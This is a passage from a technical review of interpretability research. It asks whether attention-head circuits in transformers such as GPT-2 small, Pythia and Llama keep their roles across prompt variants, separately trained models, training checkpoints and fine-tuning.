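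The attention patterns fit this account. In the full model, head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the ablated model it attends more than twice as much to "John". The attention of heads 3.0, 5.5 and 5.9 also becomes uneven. Heads 7.3 and 7.9, however, attend mainly to the second "John" even in the full model, which may be how the full model usually still reaches the right answer.

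When everything outside the circuit was ablated, most of the circuit's heads hardly changed their attention between the old and new prompts. In the full model, several changed more, especially the name movers. Evidence that a head keeps its role in an isolated circuit is therefore not enough to show that it keeps that role in the full model.

### Finding the circuit again

Nainani and colleagues then looked for circuits that matched the model on the new prompts. They started from the original circuit and restored some of the connections that the test had cut. Restoring the connections from the second "Mary" to the duplicate-token and previous-token heads brought the circuit closest to the model. This meant restoring 10 connections, and another 10 for the prompts with a third "Mary".

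| | Original | Both names twice | Right name three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in circuit | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Connections in circuit | 110 | 120 | 130 |
| Share of connections already in the original circuit | 100% | 92% | 85% |
| Logit difference, circuit | 3.119 | 1.621 | 0.974 |
| Logit difference, full model | 3.484 | 2.118 | 1.227 |

The added connections made the circuit worse at the task but more like the model. All 26 heads remained, but the procedure only adds connections, so it could not have removed any. Path patching, which Nainani and colleagues repeated for every head in the model, gives better evidence for reuse. The same name movers had the largest direct effects on the answer, and the same S-inhibition heads had the largest effects on the name movers' queries. Signals from the second "Mary" travelled through the same heads as those from the second "John", but pushed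 the answer in the opposite direction.

The paper doesn't fully explain how the model chooses between two repeated names. The model does better when the right name comes first in the opening clause, and head 2.2, a previous-token head, attends mostly to whichever name came first. The paper suggests that this head helps the model choose, but leaves a detailed study of the mechanism to later work.

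The claim that certain heads detect repetition still holds when the prompts change, and now applies to both names. The label "S-inhibition" is too narrow, since the heads it refers to can inhibit either name. The strategy "discard every repeated name" fails on the new prompts, so a claim about a head can remain true even when the strategy the head was thought to implement is wrong.

### Transfer between versions of a task

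Rai and colleagues tested the same question in GPT-2 small and in versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used four tasks: IOI, entity binding, addition and completing a repeated sequence. In entity binding, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one box. The researchers wrote several versions of each task. For IOI, they added a third person, used the passive, changed the order of the names, or replaced the names with "Person X" and "Person Y".

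They used EAP-IG, the gradient method described earlier, to find a circuit for each version, keeping 5% of the model's edges. Then they tested the circuit on other versions of the task. If $f(C_i, D_j)$ is the normalised faithfulness on version $j$ of the circuit found on version $i$, the shortfall is

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

Transfer failed if the shortfall was larger than one would expect from resampling the test prompts, which was typically about 0.06. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of versions, counting the same pair in two models as two:

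| Task | Transfer both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

One-way transfer was by far the most common result. In Llama, the circuit found on IOI prompts with three people scored 0.98 on prompts with two, higher than the 0.90 scored by the two-person circuit. But the two-person circuit scored only 0.57 on prompts with three people, compared with 0.98 for the three-person circuit. Perhaps the model uses all the same components on the harder prompts as on the easier ones, plus some others. Rai and colleagues point out that one-way transfer can also occur between two distinct mechanisms that partly overlap.

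In GPT-2 small, circuits transferred better from one name order to the other than in reverse. A circuit found on prompts with the correct name second scored 0.55 on prompts with the correct name first, close to the 0.59 scored by the circuit found on those prompts. A circuit found on prompts with the correct name first scored 0.52 on prompts with the correct name second, well below the 0.85 scored by the circuit found on those prompts. Rai and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they measured each edge's effect by ablation instead of estimating it with gradients.

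A much larger drop occurred in Qwen, on entity-binding prompts that listed eight boxes. The circuit found on questions about the first box had a faithfulness of 0.27 on questions about the eighth, compared with 0.93 for the circuit found on the eighth-box questions. The paper describes this as a fall from 0.93 to 0.27, but its detailed results give the first-box circuit a score of 0.80 on first-box questions. Circuits for boxes further apart in the list shared fewer edges and transferred less well to each other's questions.

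In all three models, the circuit found with names failed when letters replaced the names, and the circuit found with letters failed on names. In GPT-2 small, the names circuit scored 0.56 on letters, while the letters circuit scored 0.83. On names, the letters circuit scored 0.60 and the names circuit 0.73. So what researchers call the IOI circuit may be partly a circuit for handling names.

The count of 43 two-way transfers may be too high, because a circuit fails only if its score is too low. The circuit for the eighth box passed with a score of 1.22 on questions about the first box, even though it favours the right answer more strongly than the model does. The original IOI circuit would also have passed on prompts with both names repeated, although its score of 1.285 there was a sign that the test had gone wrong.

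The number of shared edges is a poor guide to whether circuits transfer. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. Even two circuits found on separate halves of the same prompts had an index of only 0.58. Since all these scores are for whole circuits, we can't tell from a failed transfer which heads have changed their role, and some or all of the heads named in a claim might still do the same thing.

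### One circuit for two tasks

A circuit can also be faithful on every kind of prompt in a dataset without there being a single mechanism behind it. Rai and colleagues showed this by mixing prompts from two unrelated tasks in equal numbers and searching for one circuit. For addition and entity binding in Llama, the scores were:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
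|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and entity-binding circuits were each nearly useless on the other task's prompts, but the mixed circuit did well on both. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. The search had combined two mechanisms, and the faithfulness score did not show this.

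The result held for all ten combinations of model and tasks tested with EAP-IG, but not always with EAP, the simpler method. With EAP, the circuit for the same mixture scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding.

If a model uses different mechanisms on different prompts for the same task, a head's average effect can misrepresent what the head does. Suppose that removing head A lowers the logit difference by 2.0 on half of the prompts and doesn't change it on the rest, while removing head B lowers it by 1.0 on every prompt. Both heads have an average effect of 1.0, but the model uses head A for the task on only half of the prompts.

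Rai and colleagues suggest grouping the prompts before searching for circuits. They estimated each edge's importance on each prompt, then clustered prompts with similar patterns. This completely separated prompts from different tasks and mostly separated the versions whose circuits had failed to transfer in either direction. For the other pairs of versions, the circuits found this way weren't consistently more distinct than those from random groups.

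### Templates and the definition of a task

Templates can matter even more than these results suggest. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on subject-verb agreement, where the model had to continue phrases such as "The book on the table" with a verb in the right form. In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no edges in common, although circuits within each group shared many. The circuits also depended on the template for IOI and for a task about years, and in a second model, Pythia-160M.

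This makes it risky to use a circuit to control a model. In one case, Wu and colleagues took a circuit that encouraged plural verbs in one sentence and patched it in another. The model then favoured singular verbs. They argue that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because people can express a task in countless ways.

Wu and colleagues propose defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. If two templates for subject-verb agreement use different circuits, they would count as two tasks, even if a linguist might treat them as one. This definition makes the scope of a claim about a head explicit. But it also makes it true by definition that one circuit covers the whole task, so if the circuit failed on new prompts, that would only show that they belong to a different task. To predict how the model will handle a new prompt, we would need to know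 which task it belongs to before searching for its circuit, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to do this yet. The boundaries between tasks would also depend on the search method and on how many edges a circuit may have.

Two circuits with few edges in common may still carry out the same algorithm. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits which looked specialised for rare or common tokens could often handle both. Wu and colleagues describe the model as using redundant algorithms for different templates, but overlap would also be low if several routes through the network did the same thing. Running the circuit for one group of templates on the other group's prompts would be a better test.

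Wu and colleagues also examined whether training models to have mostly zero weights, which tends to produce smaller circuits, could solve the problem. The sparser the model, the more the circuits for different templates overlapped. But circuits for different tasks also overlapped more, so the models may have been reusing the same few components for everything.

### The same head with different signals

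GPT-2 small may use the same heads for both orders of the names, yet a circuit found on one order does poorly on the other. Part of the reason may be that a head can receive different information on different prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents ACC++, a method for tracing this information.

Like QK attribution, ACC++ splits a head's attention score into a sum, but it uses the singular value decomposition of $W_{QK}$, a standard way to break up a matrix, instead of features from a sparse autoencoder:

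$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (x_i \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

Each term is large when the current position has a large component in direction $u_k$ and the other position has a large component in direction $v_k$. Since the residual stream is a sum of earlier outputs, we can calculate how much each earlier head or feed-forward block contributes to each term. Franco and colleagues call a single head or block's contribution to one term a signal.

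ACC++ estimates which signals matter most to an attention weight and removes them one at a time until the weight falls below a threshold. It then repeats this for the heads that sent those signals, working back through the model. This gives a circuit for a single prompt, without needing a corrupted prompt for comparison.

Franco and colleagues generated 3,000 IOI prompts with 15 different wordings, half of them with the right name first, and traced the ones the model answered correctly. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear groups, one for each order of the names. In Pythia-160M the circuits grouped by wording, and in Google's Gemma 2-2B they followed neither pattern cleanly. The groups were generally easier to separate when the researchers compared connections instead of heads, and easier still when they compared signals.

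In GPT-2 small, the most typical circuit for each order included head 9.9. However, the combined signals the head received at the final "to" in the two circuits had a negative cosine similarity, so they pointed in partly opposite directions.

- With the right name second, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at "to", so head 9.9 attends to "Kelly".
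- With the right name first, as in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the second name is the wrong one. Head 9.9 instead finds "Justin" with more general signals about parallel or repeated structure.

With invented numbers, the head's score for the right name might be made up like this:

| Channel | Right name second | Right name first |
|---|---|---|
| Second item in a pair | 5 | 0 |
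| Parallel structure | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 6 | 6 |

If the other words' scores were also the same, the head would attend equally strongly to the right name in both cases. Neither its attention pattern nor the effect of ablating it would reveal the difference.

The descriptions of the signals are less certain than the finding that the signals differ. A language model wrote each description after reading passages in which the signal was strong. The passages for the "second item" signal included computer code with variable names like "col1" and "col2". In GPT-2 small, about 63% of signals had a description that a second language model could match to the right passages better than chance. The comparison of head 9.9's inputs doesn't rely on these descriptions, but it relies on one typical circuit for each order. ACC++ selects signals by their effect on attention, not on the answer, though removing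 them often affected the model's performance on IOI too.

The "second item" signal fits the earlier finding that S-inhibition heads mostly pass on the position of the repeated name. It might also help explain why, in Rai and colleagues' experiment, the circuit for prompts with the right name first did poorly on prompts with the right name second. That circuit may lack some of the connections that carry the signal, although neither study tested this.

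### Heads, connections and signals

"The model reuses its circuit" can therefore mean several things, and each supports a different claim about head 9.9:

| What stays the same on the new prompts | Claim it supports | What may still change |
|---|---|---|
| The head | Head 9.9 contributes to the answer in both orders | Which heads affect it, and how it finds the name |
| A connection | Head 8.6 affects where head 9.9 attends in both orders | What information head 8.6 sends |
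| A signal | Head 9.9 finds the name by the same cue in both orders | How much the answer depends on this cue |

Nainani and colleagues found that GPT-2 small reused all the heads and most of the connections when a name occurred more often in the prompt. Franco and colleagues found that the model still used head 9.9 when the names swapped places, but with different signals. The two results are compatible. Wu and colleagues found two groups of templates whose circuits shared hardly any connections, but they studied a different task and compared circuits for single prompts, which vary more than circuits averaged over many prompts.

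Changing the prompt can also change which head receives a signal while the signal itself stays nearly the same. In GPT-2 small, the signals that head 3.2 received when the right name came second closely matched those that head 4.7 received when the right name came first. A researcher who looked only for the same head in both cases would miss this similarity.

The claim that head 9.9 copies whichever name its query selects still holds when the order of the names changes, because it doesn't specify how the query selects a name. The evidence for copying also came partly from the head's value and output matrices, which are the same for every prompt. The claim that the head finds the right name by its position in a pair holds only when that name comes second. Blocking the "second item" signal should therefore mainly affect prompts with the right name second, while removing the head could affect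 prompts with either order.

Franco and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave mGPT, a multilingual model, IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The model used many of the same components in all four languages, but the signals differed. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language, with Spanish and Portuguese mixing more than the others.

### Head sets on different datasets

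In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) used seven classification datasets, with eight labelled examples in each prompt. Whether the same heads mattered when the examples came from a different dataset depended on what the heads did. To label a film review correctly, a model has to recognise that the possible answers are "positive" and "negative", and also learn which of them fits which text.

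Let $h$ be a head's output at the final position, $u_y$ the unembedding vector for label $y$, and $P$ the projection onto the space that the label vectors span. With $y^*$ as the right label and $n$ labels in total, a head's scores for recognising the labels and for learning which one is right are

$$R(h) = \lVert Ph \rVert \qquad L(h) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{y \neq y^*} \frac{h \cdot (u_{y^*} - u_y)}{\lVert Ph \rVert}$$

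Suppose two labels have orthogonal unit vectors. A head that adds 3 to each label's logit has a recognition score of $\sqrt{18} \approx 4.2$ and a learning score of 0. A head that adds 1 to the correct label's logit and nothing to the other's has recognition and learning scores of 1.

Yang and colleagues compared the top 3% of heads on each score across all 21 pairs of datasets. The task-recognition heads overlapped much more between datasets than the task-learning heads did. So a claim that certain heads promote the available labels is more likely to apply to a new dataset than a claim that certain heads pick the correct label.

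Ablation supported the distinction between recognition heads and learning heads. In Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, removing the recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the learning heads reduced this share by only about 10% but lowered accuracy by about 30%.

Changing the prompts changed which heads mattered. When Yang and colleagues scrambled the letters of the example texts, leaving only the labels to learn from, removing the learning heads made little difference. When they replaced labels such as "positive" with arbitrary ones such as "1", removing the recognition heads made little difference. They take these results as evidence that the two groups of heads work independently. But the second result also limits the claim that recognition heads are the same for every task, because the model apparently recognised the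 new labels without relying much on those heads.

Recognition heads overlapped strongly with induction heads, and removing induction heads also made the model give invalid answers. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's finding that larger models hardly need induction heads to learn from examples. In these classification tasks, the right label has usually already appeared in the prompt, so a head that copies earlier tokens can supply it. Yang and colleagues also didn't protect the function-vector heads when they removed the induction heads.

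Which type of head helped more also depended on the task. Yang and colleagues saved the outputs of both types and added them to prompts without examples. For classification, the recognition heads' outputs restored much more of the accuracy. For writing positive or negative film reviews, a task with no fixed set of labels, the learning heads' outputs helped more.

### Instructions and examples

A larger change is to replace the examples with a written instruction, such as "The antonym of push is". Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, looked for heads that perform the same function for both kinds of prompt. They multiplied each head's output by the unembedding matrix and listed the ten tokens with the highest scores. On antonym prompts, the top tokens for some heads included words like "opposite" and "reverse", which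 describe the task instead of answering it. They called these heads lexical task heads.

Across 17 tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same whether the prompt used instructions or examples. The criteria were fairly lenient, since a head qualified if one of the ten tokens described the task on at least 10% of the prompts. Many heads also served several tasks. Head 16.25 produced words for "cities" when the task was to name a capital, and words for "companies" when it was to name a product's maker. The claim that this head describes the task therefore holds for more tasks than the claim that it represents cities.

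Yang and colleagues tested whether the heads did the same thing when prompts gave instructions as when they gave examples. They averaged the heads' outputs over prompts of one kind, scaled them up and patched them into prompts such as "Japan:", which don't specify a task. Outputs from both kinds of prompt raised accuracy by similar amounts. Outputs from a related task, naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect on naming its capital. The patches recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task, so in some tasks most of the performance must depend on something else.

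In 2025 Davidson and colleagues found that models mostly use different function-vector heads for instructions than for examples. This fits the result of Nam and colleagues, who could stop a model from learning a task from examples while leaving much of its ability to follow instructions. These results don't contradict the findings about heads whose output names the task, because the studies selected heads by different criteria. Those heads are good candidates for reuse when the wording changes, while function-vector heads also carry information about the prompt's format.

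The same heads can respond more strongly to some prompts than to others. Yang and colleagues found that lexical task heads had larger outputs on prompts that the model answered correctly, and that increasing their outputs corrected some of the wrong answers. Misleading examples could also activate heads for the wrong task. The model completed "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:" with "America" instead of "Dodge", because North Korea could be either the maker of the Hwasong-6 missile or its country. On prompts like this, the heads for naming a product's maker responded less, and those for naming its country responded more.

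## Comparing separately trained models and different training data

Most of the experiments described so far changed the prompts or activations of one trained model. But training the same model twice, from different random starting weights, may produce two networks that behave alike but work differently inside. If a claim about a head is meant to explain how transformers in general do a task, heads with the same role should appear in other models too. Researchers can also compare many models to check whether those with a certain kind of head behave differently from those without it.

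### Two rules for the same brackets

Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as true or false. If $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ symbols, the depth at that point is

$$d(j) = o(j) - c(j)$$

Two rules fitted the training data. The counting rule labels a string true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so that its final depth is zero. The nesting rule also requires that the depth never falls below zero, so that each closing bracket matches an earlier opening one.

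| String | Depth after each bracket | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( ) | 1, 2, 1, 0 | True | True | Training |
| ( ( | 1, 2, 1, 2 | False | False | Training |
| ) ( | 1, 0, −1, 0 | True | False | Testing only |

Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the two kinds used in training, but both rules give the same answers on those strings. Li and colleagues then tested the models on 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but broken nesting. They scored the answers by the nesting rule, so a model that always followed it would get 100% and one that always counted would get 0%.

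The models had one to three layers, with two or four heads per layer. Li and colleagues also varied the weight decay, a setting that pushes weights towards zero during training, and trained 15 models for each combination of settings. Of the 270 models, 66 followed the counting rule on every test string, and 61 of these had a single layer. Two-layer models most often scored around 90%, and three-layer models varied widely. Changing only the starting weights or the order of the training data sometimes shifted the score by more than 90 percentage points.

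Twelve one-layer models followed neither rule on the new strings, answering "true" whenever a string began with an opening bracket. This shortcut would have mislabelled half of the false strings in the familiar data, so these models must have used something else on that data.

### Heads that predict the rule

To follow the nesting rule, a model has to detect negative depth. Li and colleagues therefore looked at where each head attended from the final position, where the model gives its answer. In "( ) ) (", for example, only the third bracket has negative depth. A head that places weight 0.7 on this bracket and 0.1 on each of the others perfectly separates brackets with negative depth from the rest. Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if it perfectly separated the two kinds, in either direction, on at least 80% of the strings that contained both.

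Nearly all of these heads were of two types. Negative-depth detectors always attended more to brackets with negative depth. Sign-matching heads attended to negative depths if the string ended at a negative depth, and to the other brackets if it didn't. Sign-matching heads were much more common on familiar strings.

Models with at least one hierarchical head on familiar strings were more likely to apply the nesting rule to the new ones. Architecture and weight decay don't fully explain this. Li and colleagues compared multi-layer models with the same depth and weight decay. In each group where scores varied widely, the median model without such a head scored no better than the bottom quarter of models with one. Attention patterns on familiar data alone would therefore have allowed a useful guess about how a model would treat strings of a new kind.

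The heads were less consistent. Of those that tracked depth on familiar strings, 23% did not track it on the new ones. Since all the new strings end at depth zero, sign-matching heads should have attended to brackets with non-negative depth, but 25% of them became negative-depth detectors. For the heads that changed, a description based on familiar strings would be wrong for the new ones, even when the prediction about the model was right.

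### Flattening the attention

To see whether the models relied on these patterns, Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier positions. Wen and colleagues had proved that a transformer can handle nested brackets with uniform attention, so this change need not reduce accuracy. Accuracy on the new strings fell in models with negative-depth detectors but rose in models with sign-matching heads. Both types of head were about equally good signs that a model followed the nesting rule, but the sign-matching patterns seemed to interfere with following it. Li and colleagues suggest that these patterns are side effects of learning the rule, or that the heads malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

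Because the intervention changed all heads at once, it can't show what any one of them does. A model with a sign-matching head might improve because some other head stopped interfering. Li and colleagues also flattened heads individually and found a weaker version of the same trend. But their comparison includes only the head with the largest effect in each model, so the result may not hold for a typical sign-matching head.

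The contrast also depends on sorting heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When Li and colleagues sorted the heads by their behaviour on familiar strings instead, flattening tended to lower accuracy for both types. This may be partly because some sign-matching heads turned into negative-depth detectors. Researchers with only familiar data could have predicted which models would nest, but not which would improve without their attention patterns.

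On familiar strings, flattening lowered accuracy by an average of 0.5%. Its effects on familiar and new strings correlated at 0.24. Li and colleagues think the models have backup mechanisms that work on familiar data but fail elsewhere. They conclude that an ablation with no effect on familiar data is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

There is also a simpler possibility. Suppose a head's value is +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one. If it attends equally to all $n$ brackets, its output is

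$$\frac{o(n) - c(n)}{n}$$

which is zero exactly when the numbers are equal. Uniform attention therefore suffices for counting, and counting gives the right answer on every familiar string. A model could lose its ability to check nesting and still pass the familiar test.

### Prediction without a causal claim

Li and colleagues argue that an interpretation can be valuable even if the structure it describes has no causal role. They take the instrumentalist view from the philosophy of science that a theory's purpose is to predict observations and its concepts need not refer to real things. They compare their method to twin studies in genetics. Twin studies are correlational but highly valued, whereas editing a single gene can disrupt unrelated processes and mislead researchers. Similarly, a model's algorithm may leave visible traces in its attention patterns without using those traces.

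Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue for causal evidence in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, though they don't discuss the bracket experiment. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, which rises from correlation, to the effects of interventions, to what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on a higher one. They examined 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that readers could interpret about half of them as stronger than the evidence allowed.

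They respond to people who care only about practical success by arguing that a method that succeeds on one set of data may fail on another. A probe or steering method can work well in testing because it relies on a feature that happens to accompany the right one. To expect it to work elsewhere, researchers need evidence against other explanations that fit the test data equally well but would fail on new data.

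This objection has some force against the bracket result. Perhaps a model that learns to represent depth tends to develop both hierarchical heads and the nesting rule. The heads would then predict the rule well in any model trained the same way. But further training could flatten a head's attention while leaving the representation of depth intact, and the prediction would fail without warning. However, Li and colleagues tested their prediction on a new kind of data, and many causal claims about heads have never been tested that way. Their results support the claim that models with hierarchical heads tend to follow the nesting rule, but not the claim that these heads carry it out, and for sign-matching heads the ablations are evidence against that second claim.

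### One task, several circuits

The bracket models used different rules but reached the same accuracy on familiar data. Ordinary training can also produce different circuits in models that give the same answers.

Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, trained three transformers to follow chains of pairs. If a sequence contains "C D", "B C" and "A B" and ends with "A", the model must go from A to B to C to D. Each transformer had 12 layers with one head per layer, and all three learned the task almost perfectly. Muşat worked out their circuits from the attention patterns and checked them with ablations. In all three, the first useful head connected the two members of each pair, much as a previous-token head does for induction. The rest of the circuit differed greatly between models. Each circuit used four heads, although three would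 have been enough. There are 495 ways to choose four layers out of 12, even before deciding what each head does.

The IOI task has more than one solution too. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on nothing but a symbolic version of it. Every sequence had two names, a repeat of one of them, and a marker after which the model had to give the other name. A single layer with one head gave each name a probability of about one half. With two heads, the model was always right. One head mostly added both names to the output, while the other mostly added the right name and subtracted the repeated one. With invented numbers:

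| Contribution to the logit | Right name | Repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| Head that adds both names | 3 | 3 |
| Head that contrasts them | 3 | −3 |
| Total | 6 | 0 |

This model has no equivalent of the chain of duplicate-token heads, S-inhibition heads and name movers in GPT-2 small. A version with two layers and one head per layer used yet another mechanism, in which the first layer's output affected where the second layer attended. Adhikari suggests that large models have more complex circuits than any one task requires because they have to do many tasks. However, the model saw all 60 possible sequences in every training batch, so its perfect score doesn't show that the circuit would work on anything else. GPT-2 small has to find names at varying positions in varied sentences, which may be why it needs more steps.

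Larger models trained partly on text also vary in which heads matter for a task. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a 51-million-parameter model six times from different random starts. The training data mixed simple stories with a task of recalling a code word from earlier in the text. Xu looked for heads whose outputs began to vary more between prompts while the model was learning the task, and found a different set in each model. In one model, removing four heads in the first layer cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing four other heads in that layer made no difference. In another, the heads Xu identified were in the last two layers, and removing them cut accuracy from 53% to 27%.

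Surprisingly, removing the four first-layer heads with the same numbers as in the other model cut it to 25%. Xu concludes that both models use these four heads, but head numbers are arbitrary in separately trained models. The control for this model also removed heads only from the last two layers, so we can't tell whether removing any four first-layer heads would have had the same effect.

To compare models without relying on numbers, one can match each head to its most similar counterpart. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, did this for 26 model designs, training up to 50 copies of each. If $A_h(p)$ is a head's attention pattern on prompt $p$, written as one long vector, the head's stability is

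$$S(h) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n} \max_{h'} \; \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \cos\big(A_h(p),\, A^{(n)}_{h'}(p)\big)$$

where $P$ is the set of prompts, $n$ runs over the other $N-1$ copies, and $h'$ over the heads in the same layer of copy $n$. In a design with eight layers, average stability was close to 1 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. The middle layers were generally the least stable, especially in deeper models and on longer prompts. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that applies weight decay separately from the other updates, made heads in the deeper models more stable and hardly changed their performance.

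A high score means another copy has a head that attends to similar places, but the two heads could still produce different outputs. Two heads that mostly attend to the first token of every prompt would score highly even if they had nothing else in common. So a low score is better evidence that a head has no counterpart than a high score is that two heads do the same job.

### A shared subspace

If the heads differ, the models may still have something else in common. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looked for it in the activations of whole layers. A core is a small set of directions in a layer's activations. If $P$ projects an activation $h$ onto these directions, then

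$$h = Ph + (h - Ph)$$

The core is sufficient if the model still performs the task with only $Ph$, and necessary if performance falls to near chance with only $h - Ph$. To find candidate cores, Schiffman searched for directions along which the activations vary a lot and that the model's output is sensitive to.

Schiffman first trained three one-layer transformers on the same four-state Markov chain. Their weights had almost no similarity, but differences in internal coordinates alone could explain this. In each model, three of the 64 dimensions were necessary and sufficient. These three-dimensional cores were nearly at right angles to one another, yet after a linear change of coordinates their contents had an average correlation of about 0.99. A linear rule fitted inside each core also recovered the main quantities that describe how the chain evolves.

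Schiffman then applied the method to IOI in six language models, from GPT-2 small to a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. A core at the final token could control the answer, but removing it left most of the behaviour intact. Adding a core at the repeated name in an earlier layer accounted for more of the behaviour. In the table, a score of 1 means the model always chose the right name over the wrong one, 0.5 means it was guessing, and 0 means it always chose the wrong name.

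| Intervention | Score across the six models |
|---|---|
| Keep only the two cores at these positions | Above 0.99 |
| Reverse the core at either position | Below 0.07 |
| Remove both cores | 0.53–0.69 |

Together, the two cores had between 16 and 143 dimensions, depending on the model. Schiffman also fitted a linear map from the core at the repeated name to the core at the final token. When the first core changed, a model's own map predicted 77% of the resulting change in the second on average. Another model's map predicted 60% after Schiffman aligned the two models' activations, but none of the change when the alignment was scrambled.

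This is good evidence that very different models pass similar information between the same two places in a sentence, but not that they use similar heads, since one model could produce a core with a single head and another with five. Bali and colleagues likewise found that the residual stream was more stable than individual heads across copies of a model. However, their similarity measure for the residual stream ignores rotations and differs from the one they used for heads, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

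The claim that GPT-2 small sends a signal about the repeated name to the final token may therefore hold for many other models, but the heads identified as sending it (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) are specific to GPT-2 small.

### Heads that change jobs during training

A head's role can also change within one model as training continues. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied Pythia models at up to 154 checkpoints over 300 billion tokens of training. They used EAP-IG to search for a circuit at each checkpoint and scored the circuit's heads on tests for known roles, such as copying names.

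In the model with 160 million parameters, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and performance on IOI stayed high. A researcher who studied the model after 10 billion tokens would have labelled head 4.6 correctly, but the label would have been wrong for the last 90% of training. Similarly, Yin and Steinhardt found induction heads that turned into function-vector heads.

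Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads by measuring how much each of its steps mattered. For example, if cutting off everything that feeds the name movers lowers the logit difference by 2.0, and cutting off only the S-inhibition heads lowers it by 1.4, the S-inhibition heads account for 70% of this step. They calculated these shares for three steps, in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Once a circuit had formed, the shares stayed fairly steady and were generally above 50%. For the heads that directly affect the answer, they were above 70%.

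The evidence for a stable algorithm is strong at this fairly coarse level of description. Tigges and colleagues selected the relevant heads anew at each point, so a steady share means that some heads of the right type were still doing the step. The smallest of these models had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, though others did. Some heads in the Pythia models lower the logit of the repeated name, which helps, whereas the comparable heads in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the correct name. Tigges and colleagues studied only simple tasks and one family of models, and warn that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

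Heads can also keep their roles when the training data change, at least if the change is small. Xu examined a model with 124 million parameters and the same layout as GPT-2 small. Its developers had trained it on FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and it then continued training on OpenWebText. On sequences of random tokens, Xu counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token to be copied at least 50 times as much as uniform attention would, which is about 20% of its attention in a sequence of 256 tokens. Only five heads passed this test, the same ones before and after the switch, and their scores stayed roughly constant.

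But both collections consist of English web text, the second phase lasted only about half a billion tokens, and the model was already well trained. Xu notes that switching to computer code or other languages, or extending the second phase, might have changed the heads. The comparison also relies on recordings of attention and activations. Xu's ablations had shown that three of these heads mattered for copying at the end of the first phase, but Xu didn't report repeating them after the second.

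### What fine-tuning changes

Developers usually fine-tune a language model, meaning they train it further on narrower data, before releasing it. Instruction tuning, for instance, teaches a model to respond helpfully to requests. Researchers often study the base model, so it matters whether their claims about heads still hold after fine-tuning.

Prakash and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning strengthened a model's existing circuit for keeping track of which object is where. For arithmetic, *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) reports larger changes in the connections between components than in the components themselves. The early layers hardly changed. The connections changed most in the middle layers, and new components appeared mainly in the middle and later layers.

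Instruction tuning seems to have similarly limited effects. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) concerns anchoring, in which a number mentioned earlier pulls a model's estimate towards it. Base and instruction-tuned versions of a model shared about 64–66% of their highest-ranked connections. Circuits for low and high anchors within the same model shared 66–71%, so tuning changed the ranking only slightly more than changing the anchor did.

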